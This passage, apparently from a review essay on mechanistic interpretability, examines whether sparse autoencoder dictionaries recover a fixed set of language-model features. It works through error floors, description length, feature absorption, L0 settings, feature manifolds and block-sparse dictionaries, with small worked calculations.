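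A dictionary with an error near the floor may still be missing many features. If it had exhausted a finite set, the error would stop falling at a definite width, but the formula has no such width. For k = 32, it gives an error of about 0.30 at 16 million latents and 0.25 at a billion, and the error keeps falling slowly after that.

The floor can't be a true limit either, since an infinitely wide dictionary could have no error. The fitted value describes the widths that Gao and colleagues tested. They suggest the floor might reflect noise or other unstructured parts of the activations, which dictionaries learn extremely slowly.

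Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the best linear prediction of the error from the original activation, then measured what this prediction missed. In middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the unpredicted part stayed about the same size across widths when sparsity was held fixed. Dictionaries trained on that part alone reconstructed it poorly and had less interpretable latents, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered features. Most of the missing features seem to be in the part that shrinks with width, so a layer can have a high error floor and still have many features left to find.

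Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor for only six of their 68 layers, because the others lacked dictionaries at enough widths. Among these six, the floor was higher in layers whose activations lay on more strongly curved surfaces and varied in more independent ways. The researchers then trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces. Curvature was the best predictor of the error that remained at the largest width, and the dictionaries reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error. Six layers is a small sample, and the released dictionaries had different training budgets at different widths. Still, the results fit the idea that a floor comes from a mismatch between curved data and sums of straight directions, regardless of how many features remain.

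Plateaus can also come from the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports a separate plateau in explained variance for each dictionary size.

### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a rule that does pick out a particular width. Imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each input, we have to say which latents are active and how strongly. If L0 latents are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

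L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same accuracy, but identifying each one takes more bits. The best dictionary is the one that encodes the activations in the fewest total bits.

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 active at a time and 7 bits per strength, the message is about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. For a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, the formula gives about 2,000 bits. The paper reports 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. With either figure, the 25,000-latent dictionary has the shortest message, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

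Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary would add one bit for each active latent. The total number of bits would fall only if the number of active latents could drop from 65 to 62 or fewer without increasing the error. So the rule doesn't always favor a wider dictionary, as judging by sparsity alone would.

The rule also limits splitting. Suppose a network has two on-off features, each active on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or it can have three latents: one for both features together and one for each feature alone. The three-latent dictionary always has fewer active latents on average. But if the features are independent, its message is slightly longer, at 0.95 bits per input compared with 0.94. If both features are active together on 8% of inputs, the three latents need only 0.69 bits, so the rule selects them instead.

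The network has two features in both cases, which differ only in how often those features occur together in the text. So the rule finds the most economical code for a particular collection of inputs, and that code may have more entries than the network has features.

The answer also depends on how much error we accept. Ayonrinde and colleagues first set a tolerance for error, then compare only the dictionaries that meet it. In their example with images of handwritten digits, the best dictionary had latents for pen strokes, while much wider ones had latents resembling whole digits and narrower ones had small fragments. A stricter or looser tolerance could have favored a different width, even though strokes are a sensible way to describe digits. Later work also compares dictionaries at a set level of error. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares dictionaries for a vision model by the bits they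 need at a chosen distortion of 0.2, and *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) looks for the shortest code within a given error limit.

For large language models, the rule may not give a stopping point at any width that researchers have tried. We can combine it with Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, again allowing 7 bits per strength. To reach an error of 0.30, a dictionary of 131,072 latents would need about 265 active at a time, if the formula still holds with so many, and the message would be about 6,400 bits. The message falls to about 2,200 bits with 1 million latents and about 1,000 with 16 million, so the widest dictionary is by far the best of the three under this rule.

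There is some evidence that description length can identify the true number of features when one exists. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite experiments by Bricken and colleagues on artificial data, in which the entropy bounced at dictionary sizes that matched the number of features. They saw a similar bounce in description length for the handwritten digits, but nobody knows whether those have a correct number of features. A bounce at the same width over a wide range of tolerances and texts would be much better evidence for a fixed set, but the digit experiment used only one tolerance and one collection of images.

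## Telling single features from combinations of features

If the finest latents are mixtures of broader ones, we learn little about a fixed set of features by counting latents. A wider dictionary could even be a worse guide to what the network represents, because widening it would move its latents away from that set.

### Why sparsity rewards combinations

In 2024 several researchers argued that the sparsity penalty pushes dictionaries toward latents that represent combinations of features. Suppose a layer has three features at right angles, each with strength 1 when active. Two are common and occur together on 10% of inputs. The third is rare and occurs alone. A dictionary with three latents could have one for each feature. It could also ignore the rare feature and have one latent for each common feature alone and one for both together.

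With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1, two separate latents for the common features add 0.2 to the loss when both features are active, because each has an activation of 1. A combined latent along the sum of their directions has an activation of 1.41 and adds only 0.14. This lowers the average loss over all inputs by about 0.006. A latent for the rare feature would remove a squared error of 1 whenever that feature occurs, but would add 0.1 to the penalty. The combined latent therefore gives a lower loss if the rare feature occurs on fewer than about 0.6% of inputs.

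A fourth latent could represent the rare feature, but training might use it for something else. If the two common features occur together in varying proportions, a second mixture, with more of one and less of the other, could lower the loss further. A language model presumably has many features that often occur together, so a huge number of mixtures could be more common than its rarest features.

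This argument offers another explanation of the many latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found. Suppose the network represents "the" and the topic separately, rather than having one feature for each combination. A latent for "the" in abstract algebra would then be the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for abstract algebra. All such latents would be similar because each includes the direction for "the".

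### When a blue square is as good as blue and square

In the example of three colors and three shapes, the dictionary with nine latents such as "blue square" needs only one active latent where the six-latent dictionary needs two. But its reconstructions are exact only if the strengths of color and shape are always in the same ratio. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and the latent for "blue square" lies halfway between them. This latent can reproduce blue and square when both have strength 1 or both have strength 0.5. But if blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, its closest approximation is 0.75 of each. Activating more latents doesn't fully remove the error, because every latent in this dictionary adds as much color as shape.

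The table gives the average squared error divided by the average squared length of the activations. In the last column, the two strengths are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Dictionary | Active latents | Strengths always equal | Strengths vary independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six latents | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Six latents | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Nine latents | 1 | 0% | 12.5% |
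| Nine latents | Up to 2 | 0% | 8.3% |

When only one latent can be active, the mixtures do better in both columns, and widening the dictionary improves them further. A dictionary with four mixtures for each pair, at evenly spaced ratios, has 36 latents for six features, and its error is never more than 4% of an activation's squared length. When two latents can be active and the strengths vary, the six single features are clearly better. If the strengths are always equal, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly with two active latents, and an L1 penalty would favor the mixtures.

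The richness condition in Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem requires this kind of variation in strengths. The table also shows that this variation isn't enough if the analyst allows too few active latents.

### Breaking latents down with a second autoencoder

Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents in a wide dictionary are combinations of features. They trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, treating each direction as an activation vector. They call this second network a meta-SAE and its latents meta-latents. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The number could vary between directions, since some latents might have more parts than others.

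GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

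To check these breakdowns, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents that make up one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. This is a fairly easy test, because the four wrong answers were random latents and a single meta-latent such as "Germany" could often rule them out. The descriptions may also have contained hints of the correct answer, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each one after seeing descriptions of all the latents that used that meta-latent, about 85 on average, including the one it later had to identify.

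The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from a smaller GPT-2 dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Latents in wide dictionaries therefore seem to have a lot in common with combinations of latents from narrow ones.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. That is far more than chance. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of another random direction. But the other 45% could consist of several things:

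- more parts, which the meta-SAE missed because it had too few meta-latents or used too few at once;
- errors in the wide dictionary's own directions;
- a component that belongs to Einstein alone.

If a large share of the dictionary's direction for Einstein is specific to him, the network could have a single Einstein feature whose direction leans toward those for scientists and Germany. We would expect this under the 2023 conjecture that related features have similar directions. If every pair of features in a group had a cosine of 0.55, one shared direction would explain about 55% of the variance, even though each feature was separate. A meta-SAE could find that shared direction, and people could reasonably label it "scientists".

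The example of colors and shapes shows that a partial breakdown can be misleading. We can rebuild "blue square" perfectly from "blue" and "square", but we can also approximate "blue" with equal amounts of "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", because the blue parts add up while the shapes are spread over three directions. This explains 75% of "blue", more than the meta-SAE explained of the average GPT-2 latent, even though "blue" is a single feature in this example. The meta-SAE experiment is therefore good evidence that fine latents share structure, but much weaker evidence that they consist of nothing else.

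### Parent features that return

Peng and colleagues agree that dictionaries contain mixtures, which they call molecules. But they think the mixtures form because a dictionary has too few latents, or too few active at once, and they expect the mixtures to break down into single features when dictionaries are large enough.

Their example has three features at right angles: pet, dog and cat. Every text in this example is about a dog or a cat, so "pet" is always active along with one of the other two, and every active feature has strength 1. The best dictionary depends on how many latents it can devote to this family:

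- With one latent, it combines two parts of "pet" with one part each of "dog" and "cat". The latent is active on every text about a pet but can't distinguish dogs from cats.
- With two latents, it has one for "pet plus dog" and one for "pet plus cat". Each text needs only one active latent and the reconstruction is exact, but no latent is active on all the texts about pets.
- With three latents, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, so a latent for pets in general is available again.

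The example explains how a parent feature could vanish at intermediate widths, but not why it would return, because two latents already give an exact reconstruction and a third would only increase the number of active latents. "Pet plus dog" is like "blue square" with strengths that are always equal. If the strengths of "pet" and "dog" varied independently, as in the last column of the table above, the two mixtures would leave an error of 12.5%, which the third latent could remove.

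Theorem 3 in the same paper includes this kind of variation. It assumes that features come in families of one parent and two children, and that exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. Neither child may be too rare within its family, each family must often occur without any other given family, and the strengths must vary over their whole range. If the dictionary also has the right number of active latents, then each sufficiently common family gets three separate latents, which are active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and the two children. A dictionary of width m has room for only m/3 families, and how common a family must be depends on the total prevalence of the rest. The proof uses the same steps as the recovery principle, so its constant is just as impractical. The theorem mainly shows that a dictionary can have latents for a parent and both its children even when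 they are strictly dependent.

To test the prediction, the researchers used labels that don't depend on any dictionary. They gave the Gemini embedding model 200,000 common English words, one at a time. The parent label was a word's first letter and the child label was its first two letters. For each label, they used half the words to pick the latent that best detected the label and the other half to test that latent. They scored the latent by F1, which is high only if it is active on most words with the label and on few others.

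The F1 score for words starting with "a" fell as the dictionaries grew, then rose again at larger widths. The table shows how many test words activated the best "a" latent at three of the nine widths.

| Width | Words starting "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, the "a" latent did not activate on most words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as", and separate latents detected between 78% and 89% of these words. Researchers use the term feature absorption for cases where a broad latent fails to activate but a more specific one does. At width 131,072, the dictionary had one latent for almost all words starting with "a" and separate latents for the four pairs of letters. For some other letters, the share of words detected by the single-letter latent fell and rose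 in a similar way.

The researchers ran the same kind of test on the countries and continents of cities and on the biological classification of species. Averaged over both embedding models, detection was best at width 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of all three hierarchies. When the text was only a city's name, no width had a reliable latent for continents, so they had to embed a question such as "what continent is Paris in" instead. Whether we find a latent for a category can therefore depend on the text we give the network as well as on the dictionary.

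These results count against the simple version of the 2023 conjecture, in which broad latents split and never return. But the two widest dictionaries also had more active latents per text, so we can't attribute the return of the "a" latent to width alone. When Peng and colleagues used the same number of active latents, 128, at smaller widths, the dip in the "a" score disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. The matched comparison covered only five widths and left out 2,048, so a brief dip could still exist there.

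The matched result fits the view that the fixed set lies among the coarser latents, since broad latents should then return when more latents can be active. It also fits a fixed set with several levels of generality, since the widest dictionary has latents for both the letters and the pairs. The result undermines splitting as evidence that features have no natural level of detail, at least in this example, because a setting chosen by the analyst seems to have caused the split.

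### The widest dictionary as a standard

Peng and colleagues also tried to show that the latents at intermediate widths are mixtures. They wrote each one as a weighted sum of latents from the 131,072-entry dictionary, which they used as stand-ins for single features. The "ab" latent at width 2,048 was 0.85 of the widest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 of its "a" direction. The "ap" and "as" latents had similar amounts of "a". The pet example predicts this pattern.

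In a dictionary of width 4,096, one latent was active on general uses of the word "transform", on electrical transformers, and on questions about the Transformers films that didn't contain the word. The researchers could rebuild its direction from 17 latents in the widest dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.975 to the original. The five largest positive contributions came from latents for the word itself, the films, the idea of change, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. Each of these five seemed to have a single meaning when the researchers looked at example texts.

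Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE to rebuild a wide dictionary's latents from a few percent as many meta-latents, and concluded that the wide dictionary's latents were mixtures. Peng and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, that narrow dictionaries' latents were mixtures, after rebuilding them from a wide dictionary's. They studied different networks, so both could be right. But "blue" can be mostly rebuilt from finer latents, and "blue square" from coarser ones, so rebuilding one set of latents from another doesn't show which set is basic.

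There is also a risk of circularity. Each "a" latent at width 131,072 counts as a single feature because the researchers chose that dictionary as the standard. They acknowledge that its latents are only stand-ins for single features. If a dictionary of a million latents broke them down further, they would count as mixtures too. The table of test words avoids this problem because a word's spelling doesn't depend on any sparse dictionary.

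Another result doesn't use the stand-ins either. If latents for "ab", "ap" and so on all contain some of the "a" direction, their directions should be similar. If the widest dictionary has separated them, this similarity should mostly disappear. The researchers compared the 22 latents that best detected words starting with "a" and various second letters, including the latent for "a" itself. Between widths 32,768 and 131,072, the median cosine between pairs fell from 0.144 to 0.008. The first figure is close to the cosine of 0.15 that two latents would have if each consisted of 0.85 of its own direction and 0.36 of "a", with the three directions at right angles.

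The fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that related features always have similar directions. But the number of active latents also doubled between the two dictionaries, from 64 to 128, so again width may not be the cause. And the low cosine at the larger width doesn't show that the network's own directions are nearly perpendicular. When a child feature is active only if its parent is, a dictionary can move part of the parent's direction from one latent to the other without changing the result. For example,

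pet + 0.5 × dog = 1.5 × pet + 0.5 × (dog − pet)

Both sides use two active latents on the same texts. If the network's directions for "ab" and "ap" both had a component along "a", a dictionary could still give them perpendicular latents and make the "a" latent more active to compensate. This is why Theorem 3 does not determine the directions.

The same difference between activity and direction appears in artificial data. Peng and colleagues built data from 1,024 families, each with a parent and two children. In one setting with the correct number of active latents, over 90% of the latents at every width had a match in all wider dictionaries when matched by activity. When matched by direction, the share was 62% at width 128 and rose to 92% at width 2,048. We would expect this if latents in narrow dictionaries mix parents with children but are already active on the right inputs.

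### When too few latents are active

The sparsity setting matters even when features don't form families. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features to test what happens when L0, the average number of active latents, differs from the true number of active features.

In their smallest experiment, five features at right angles were each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five directions. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct directions. Training still moved the SAE away from them, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component along the direction of the feature they tended to occur with. When that feature instead tended to be absent when the others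 were present, the component was negative.

Negative mixtures could be widespread in language models, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative component for Harry Potter. A person reading the texts that most strongly activate this latent probably wouldn't notice that component.

A larger experiment had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 at 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were especially bad. With L0 at 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct. An SAE built from the 50 true directions had a squared error of 4.88 with L0 at 5, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, whose directions were wrong. At L0 values of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one. In the color and shape table,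 mixtures likewise halve the error when strengths vary and one latent is active.

Researchers usually prefer the SAE with the lower error at a given sparsity. If that sparsity is too strict, they would reject a perfect dictionary. The same problem weakens the argument that a wide dictionary must be closer to the true features because it reconstructs activations better.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features. In a good dictionary, most latents are irrelevant to any given input, so their directions should have dot products near zero with that input's activation vector. If the latents are mixtures of features, many irrelevant ones will have some overlap with the vector. They compute these dot products for all latents on a batch of inputs, rank them from highest to lowest, and look at a value well down the list. In the experiment with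 50 features, this value was lowest when L0 was 11, the correct number.

For two small language models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the measure rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on more than 100 tasks that require classifying text using only a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and all the L0 targets for Google DeepMind's second collection, which covers different models, are below 200. If those values are too low, researchers may have seen far more splitting than they would have with better settings. Peng and colleagues make a similar claim about Claude 3 Sonnet. They predict that the sparsity penalty was so strong that each latent for a place in San Francisco includes a direction for the city as a whole, which makes the latents' directions similar.

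The evidence for one correct L0 is less clear in language models than in artificial data. In one layer of Gemma, the measure was low across a wide, shallow region, with no definite minimum. In another layer, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others in the same dictionary. The classification tasks also use categories that people chose, so defenders of the interest-relative reading could say that 200 is just the best setting for those categories. The idea of a true number of active features also depends on the activations being sums of definite features.

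### Splitting without true features

Dorrell explains splitting without that assumption. He starts from the loss with an L1 penalty and works out what must be true of any dictionary that no small change can improve. The activations can come from any source, so the results would hold even if the network had no definite features.

One of these results concerns pairs of latents in which one is active only when the other is, such as "labrador" and "dog". Take the activation of "labrador" on each input, subtract its average, and rescale so that the value is −1 whenever the latent is off. Call the result u, and let θ be the angle between the two latents' directions. In an optimal dictionary,

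−cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values of u on inputs where "dog" is off

Since every labrador is a dog, "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, and u is always −1 on those inputs. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" if "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. Training can instead split "dog" into latents for different breeds, or keep a latent for dogs that doesn't activate on labradors.

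As with the two common features that occur together, one latent along the sum of the directions needs less total activation than two separate latents. Here the reduction applies to every labrador, whether or not the network represents dogs and breeds separately.

Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE for GPT-2. Among about 3,700 latents that were active often enough to test, no pair violated it on the kind of text used for training. But some pairs did when he applied the SAE to French or German Wikipedia, to computer code, or to other layers of the network. For example, a latent that responds to French loanwords in English text was active across much of French Wikipedia. There, it was active whenever a latent for words like "as" was, making it that latent's parent. So whether two latents form a hierarchy can depend on the text, even with the same network and dictionary.

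The same condition also favors some dictionaries that someone who believes in a fixed set of features would want. Latents pass if switching one off leaves the others free to vary over their full range. Features that vary independently therefore tend to be stable, which resembles the richness condition. Groups of latents that are never active together can also be stable, and many fine mixtures are of this kind, so passing the test doesn't tell us whether a dictionary has found independent features or such groups.

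This account seems to conflict with the return of the "a" latent. It also seems to conflict with a result from Peng and colleagues, who found 114,762 pairs in their widest dictionary for Gemini in which a broad "parent" latent was usually active when a narrower "child" latent was. Part of the conflict comes from different definitions. Peng and colleagues counted a pair if the parent was active on roughly 70% or more of the child's texts, while Dorrell's condition rules out only pairs in which the parent is always active when the child is.

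The loss is probably more important. Peng and colleagues fixed the number of active latents at 128 and used no L1 penalty, so activating both a parent and a child latent added no penalty as long as both fit among the 128. An L1 penalty is lower for one combined latent than for separate parent and child latents, however many latents are available. A parent feature could therefore reappear in a dictionary trained without the penalty and stay missing from one trained with it, even if researchers trained both on exactly the same activations. Dorrell's results don't rule out a fixed set of features, but they show that splitting would occur with an L1 penalty whether or not the network had such a set.

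## Telling separate features from slices of a continuous quantity

Even a single feature can also split without end if it is a continuous quantity, because a wider dictionary can always cut it into thinner slices. The compass heading used earlier was a made-up example, but language models seem to contain real ones.

### The circle of weekdays

In 2024, Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. A circle places every day next to both of its neighbors, whereas ordering the days from Monday to Sunday along a single direction would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

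Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more of them in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences that differed in only one thing, such as an age, a temperature, a color or a year. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed gradually too.

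Temperatures and colors are better examples of endless splitting than weekdays, because there is always another value between any two. There are only seven weekdays, so a dictionary with one latent per day would have nothing left to split.

### How many latents a circle needs

Suppose a network stores a quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1, and only one latent can be active at a time. A latent can be more or less active, but its direction is fixed. If a point lies at an angle φ from that direction, the best reconstruction misses it by sin φ. To keep the error at or below e, a latent can only serve points within arcsin(e) on either side, which is an arc of 2 arcsin(e). The whole circle is 2π, so the number of latents needed is

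N = π / arcsin(e)

rounded up. An error of 0.1 takes 32 latents and an error of 0.01 takes 315. The number keeps growing as we ask for more accuracy, although the network still has one feature.

This growth comes from the limit of one active latent. If two can be active, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly, because every point lies between two of them. With an L1 penalty, however, slicing more finely still lowers the loss, because the total activation needed for an exact reconstruction is 1 when a latent lines up with the point and more when the point lies between two latents. The table shows the effect for evenly spaced latents.

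| Latents | Largest error, one active | Average total activation, two active and no error | Cosine between neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 1.273 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 38% | 1.055 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 13% | 1.006 | 0.97 |
| 32 | 9.8% | 1.003 | 0.98 |
| 315 | 1.0% | 1.00003 | 0.9998 |

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, using an L1 penalty. In each case the latents spread around the circle, each active on its own arc. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents. The later gains were slight because going from 8 to 24 latents lowers the penalty by less than 5% (third column). Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which 1,000 latents with random directions give a lower training loss than the best possible pair of latents.

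### How a dictionary divides its latents

Every latent that covers another slice of a common quantity is unavailable for a rarer feature. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of allocation. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of feature i, and let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the average loss on that feature when the dictionary gives it nᵢ latents. The best dictionary of width N minimizes

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

subject to the nᵢ adding up to N. In other words, each additional latent should go wherever it lowers the total loss most.

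For example, suppose a circular feature is active on 10% of inputs and the L1 coefficient is 0.1. Going from 8 to 24 latents on the circle lowers the average loss by about 0.0005, or 0.00003 per added latent. A latent for a separate on-off feature with prevalence p lowers it by about 0.9p. Slicing the circle more finely therefore lowers the loss more per latent than finding a separate feature that occurs on fewer than about one input in 30,000.

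The benefit of another slice shrinks quickly, though. In Claude 3 Sonnet's widest dictionary, concepts tended to get their own latent if they occurred about once in 12 million tokens. A dictionary wide enough to include features that rare would, by this calculation, give the circle about 100 latents. Even a thousand such circles would use less than 1% of the Sonnet dictionary's 12 million live latents, so circles can produce a lot of splitting while taking up little of a dictionary.

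Features with more dimensions can take far more. In their general model, Michaud and colleagues assume that prevalence falls as 1/i^(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as 1/n^β. The best allocation then gives the feature ranked i a number of latents proportional to

1 / i^((1+α)/(1+β))

If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width. If β is less than α, the exponent in this formula is above 1, so the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary gets, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary 100 times as wide finds about 29 times as many features.

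For the circle, the part of the loss that more latents can remove falls as 1/n², so β is about 2 and slices of the circle don't take up most of the latents. For the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of only about 0.05. Their simulation in which 100 million latents found 3 million features had one continuous feature, which was the most common feature and took up the other 97 million latents.

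They leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this. To estimate α, they ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often each was active. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57, from which they inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula this exponent equals 1 + α, so α would be negative and slicing couldn't take over. I wouldn't rely on either conclusion, because a latent's frequency may differ a lot from a feature's prevalence.

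They also looked for latents with almost the same direction, which finely sliced manifolds should produce. In Gemma Scope dictionaries, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbor with a cosine above 0.97. In the dictionary they examined more closely, those neighbors were all dead. Close neighbors were more common in Google's image classifier InceptionV1, but some could be plain duplicates. This check can only detect fine slicing, because coarser slices have lower cosines. As the table shows, neighbors on a circle cut into eight slices have a cosine of 0.71.

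The strongest evidence against wider dictionaries slicing a feature ever more finely comes from features that vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the center vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about 2d latents for a feature in d dimensions, enough for one latent in each direction along each axis. A likely reason is that the encoder selects slices with a threshold, so a latent can't select the same slice at every strength. For example, a latent with a threshold of 0.9 is active within 26 degrees of its direction for points at distance 1, within 63 degrees at distance 2, and never at distance 0.5.

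This is a limitation of the encoder, so it may not apply to every dictionary. Michaud and colleagues tested two designs that use thresholds. A TopK dictionary instead ranks its latents, and if its offsets are zero, making one feature stronger doesn't change their order. Such a dictionary could therefore keep dividing a continuous quantity into slices even when feature strengths vary.

### Dimensions and active latents

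The circle calculation extends to features with more dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature whose values fill at least a small patch of directions in a d-dimensional space. If at most k latents can be active on it, and k is less than d, then keeping the relative error below e takes at least

C × (1/e)^((d−k)/k)

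latents, where C depends on d, k and the size of the patch. With k = 1, the exponent is d − 1, so the requirement grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For six dimensions and an error of 0.1, the bound is 100,000 times C with one active latent, 100 times C with two and 10 times C with three. With six active, six latents reconstruct every value exactly.

Dalili and Mahdavi let a latent's activation be negative, so one direction also covers the opposite side of the circle. That halves the number of latents needed, to 16 for an error of 0.1 and 158 for an error of 0.01.

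Endless splitting of a continuous feature, like composite latents, can thus result from allowing too few active latents. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on artificial data with features of known dimensions. They counted how many latents were needed to account for 90% of a TopK dictionary's contribution to a feature. When they reduced the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the count rose from about 32 to 647 for features with 16 dimensions but stayed near 8 for features with four.

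An L1 penalty encourages slicing even without such a limit. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a dictionary has one latent along each axis of a feature's space, adding a latent in almost any other direction within that space lowers the loss. The proof assumes the best possible activations for each input and a penalty that isn't too large. It covers points at a fixed distance from the center, but the loss would also fall for a mix of distances, because it falls at each one. This result supports the idea that the early plateau came from the encoder. Dalili and Mahdavi don't claim that TopK training must split features this way.

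### Local detectors in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish several ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents together represent every point, like a set of axes. In shattering, each latent covers its own region and rarely overlaps with the others. In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small group is enough to represent the manifold.

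Llama's manifolds were mostly diluted. The researchers added latents one at a time, choosing whichever improved the reconstruction most, and the reconstruction kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupied. Many individual latents still behaved like local detectors. On the manifold for years, for instance, a latent's activation rose and fell smoothly over a limited range that overlapped its neighbors' ranges. Neuroscientists have found similar patterns in neurons that each respond most strongly to a particular direction of movement.

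Bhalla and colleagues suggest that slicing could also explain why dictionaries trained from different seeds disagree, since there are many equally good ways to cut up a manifold. For a circle, this could explain differences in when latents are active, but not in their directions. If we rotate a ring of 24 latents by half a slice, each latent's direction still has a cosine of 0.99 with that of a latent in the original ring. But if each latent is either fully on or off, the correlation between the activations of these two latents is only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose found low overlap using directions and encoder weights, so explaining their result would require manifolds with more dimensions or some other cause.

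By the same calculation, if a slice covers one twenty-fourth of a circle and a wider dictionary cuts it into four, its activity has a correlation of only about 0.5 with that of any of its parts. In the embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied, roughly 60% or more of the latents at width 4,096 had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7 in every wider dictionary. Most of these latents are therefore unlikely to be slices that get thinner as the dictionary grows. Slicing could still be common among the other latents in those models and in language model layers like the one in Llama.

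### Dictionaries made of subspaces

If a feature needs several dimensions, a dictionary could give it several directions at once. In a block-sparse dictionary, each entry is a block of directions, and the sparsity limit applies to the number of active blocks, not to the number of directions used within them. A single block can therefore represent a whole circle, and cutting the circle into slices would only use more blocks.

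Dalili and Mahdavi trained a dictionary of 4,096 groups, each with six directions, on GPT-2 and compared it with three ordinary dictionary designs with the same total number of directions. They tested ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months and colors. In the ordinary dictionaries, other latents had taken over an average of 46% to 55% of a family's representation from its main latents, compared with 24% for the groups. Using a single group, a simple classifier correctly identified which member of a family was present 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the best ordinary design using up to six latents.

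However, GPT-2 predicted text slightly less well from the groups' reconstructions, and written descriptions of the groups were worse at predicting when the groups would be active. With only two directions per group, the 24% figure rose to 43%, close to the figure for the best ordinary dictionary.

*Structuring Sparsity*, by Fel and colleagues, gives a clear example from vision. InceptionV1 has neurons that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Ordinary SAEs add latents that fill most of the gaps between those ranges. A single block stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole manifold, so this feature was no longer split. Fel and colleagues also found that blocks for Meta's vision model DINOv3 used about three dimensions on average, even when given 16.

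Blocks don't always prevent features from splitting. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) made artificial data from 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curved, with four active on each input. Some features split, nearly always between two blocks, and this happened even when there were as many blocks as features. With eight active blocks instead of four, every feature split. But at the standard setting, each feature had a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so nothing about the features made splitting unavoidable.

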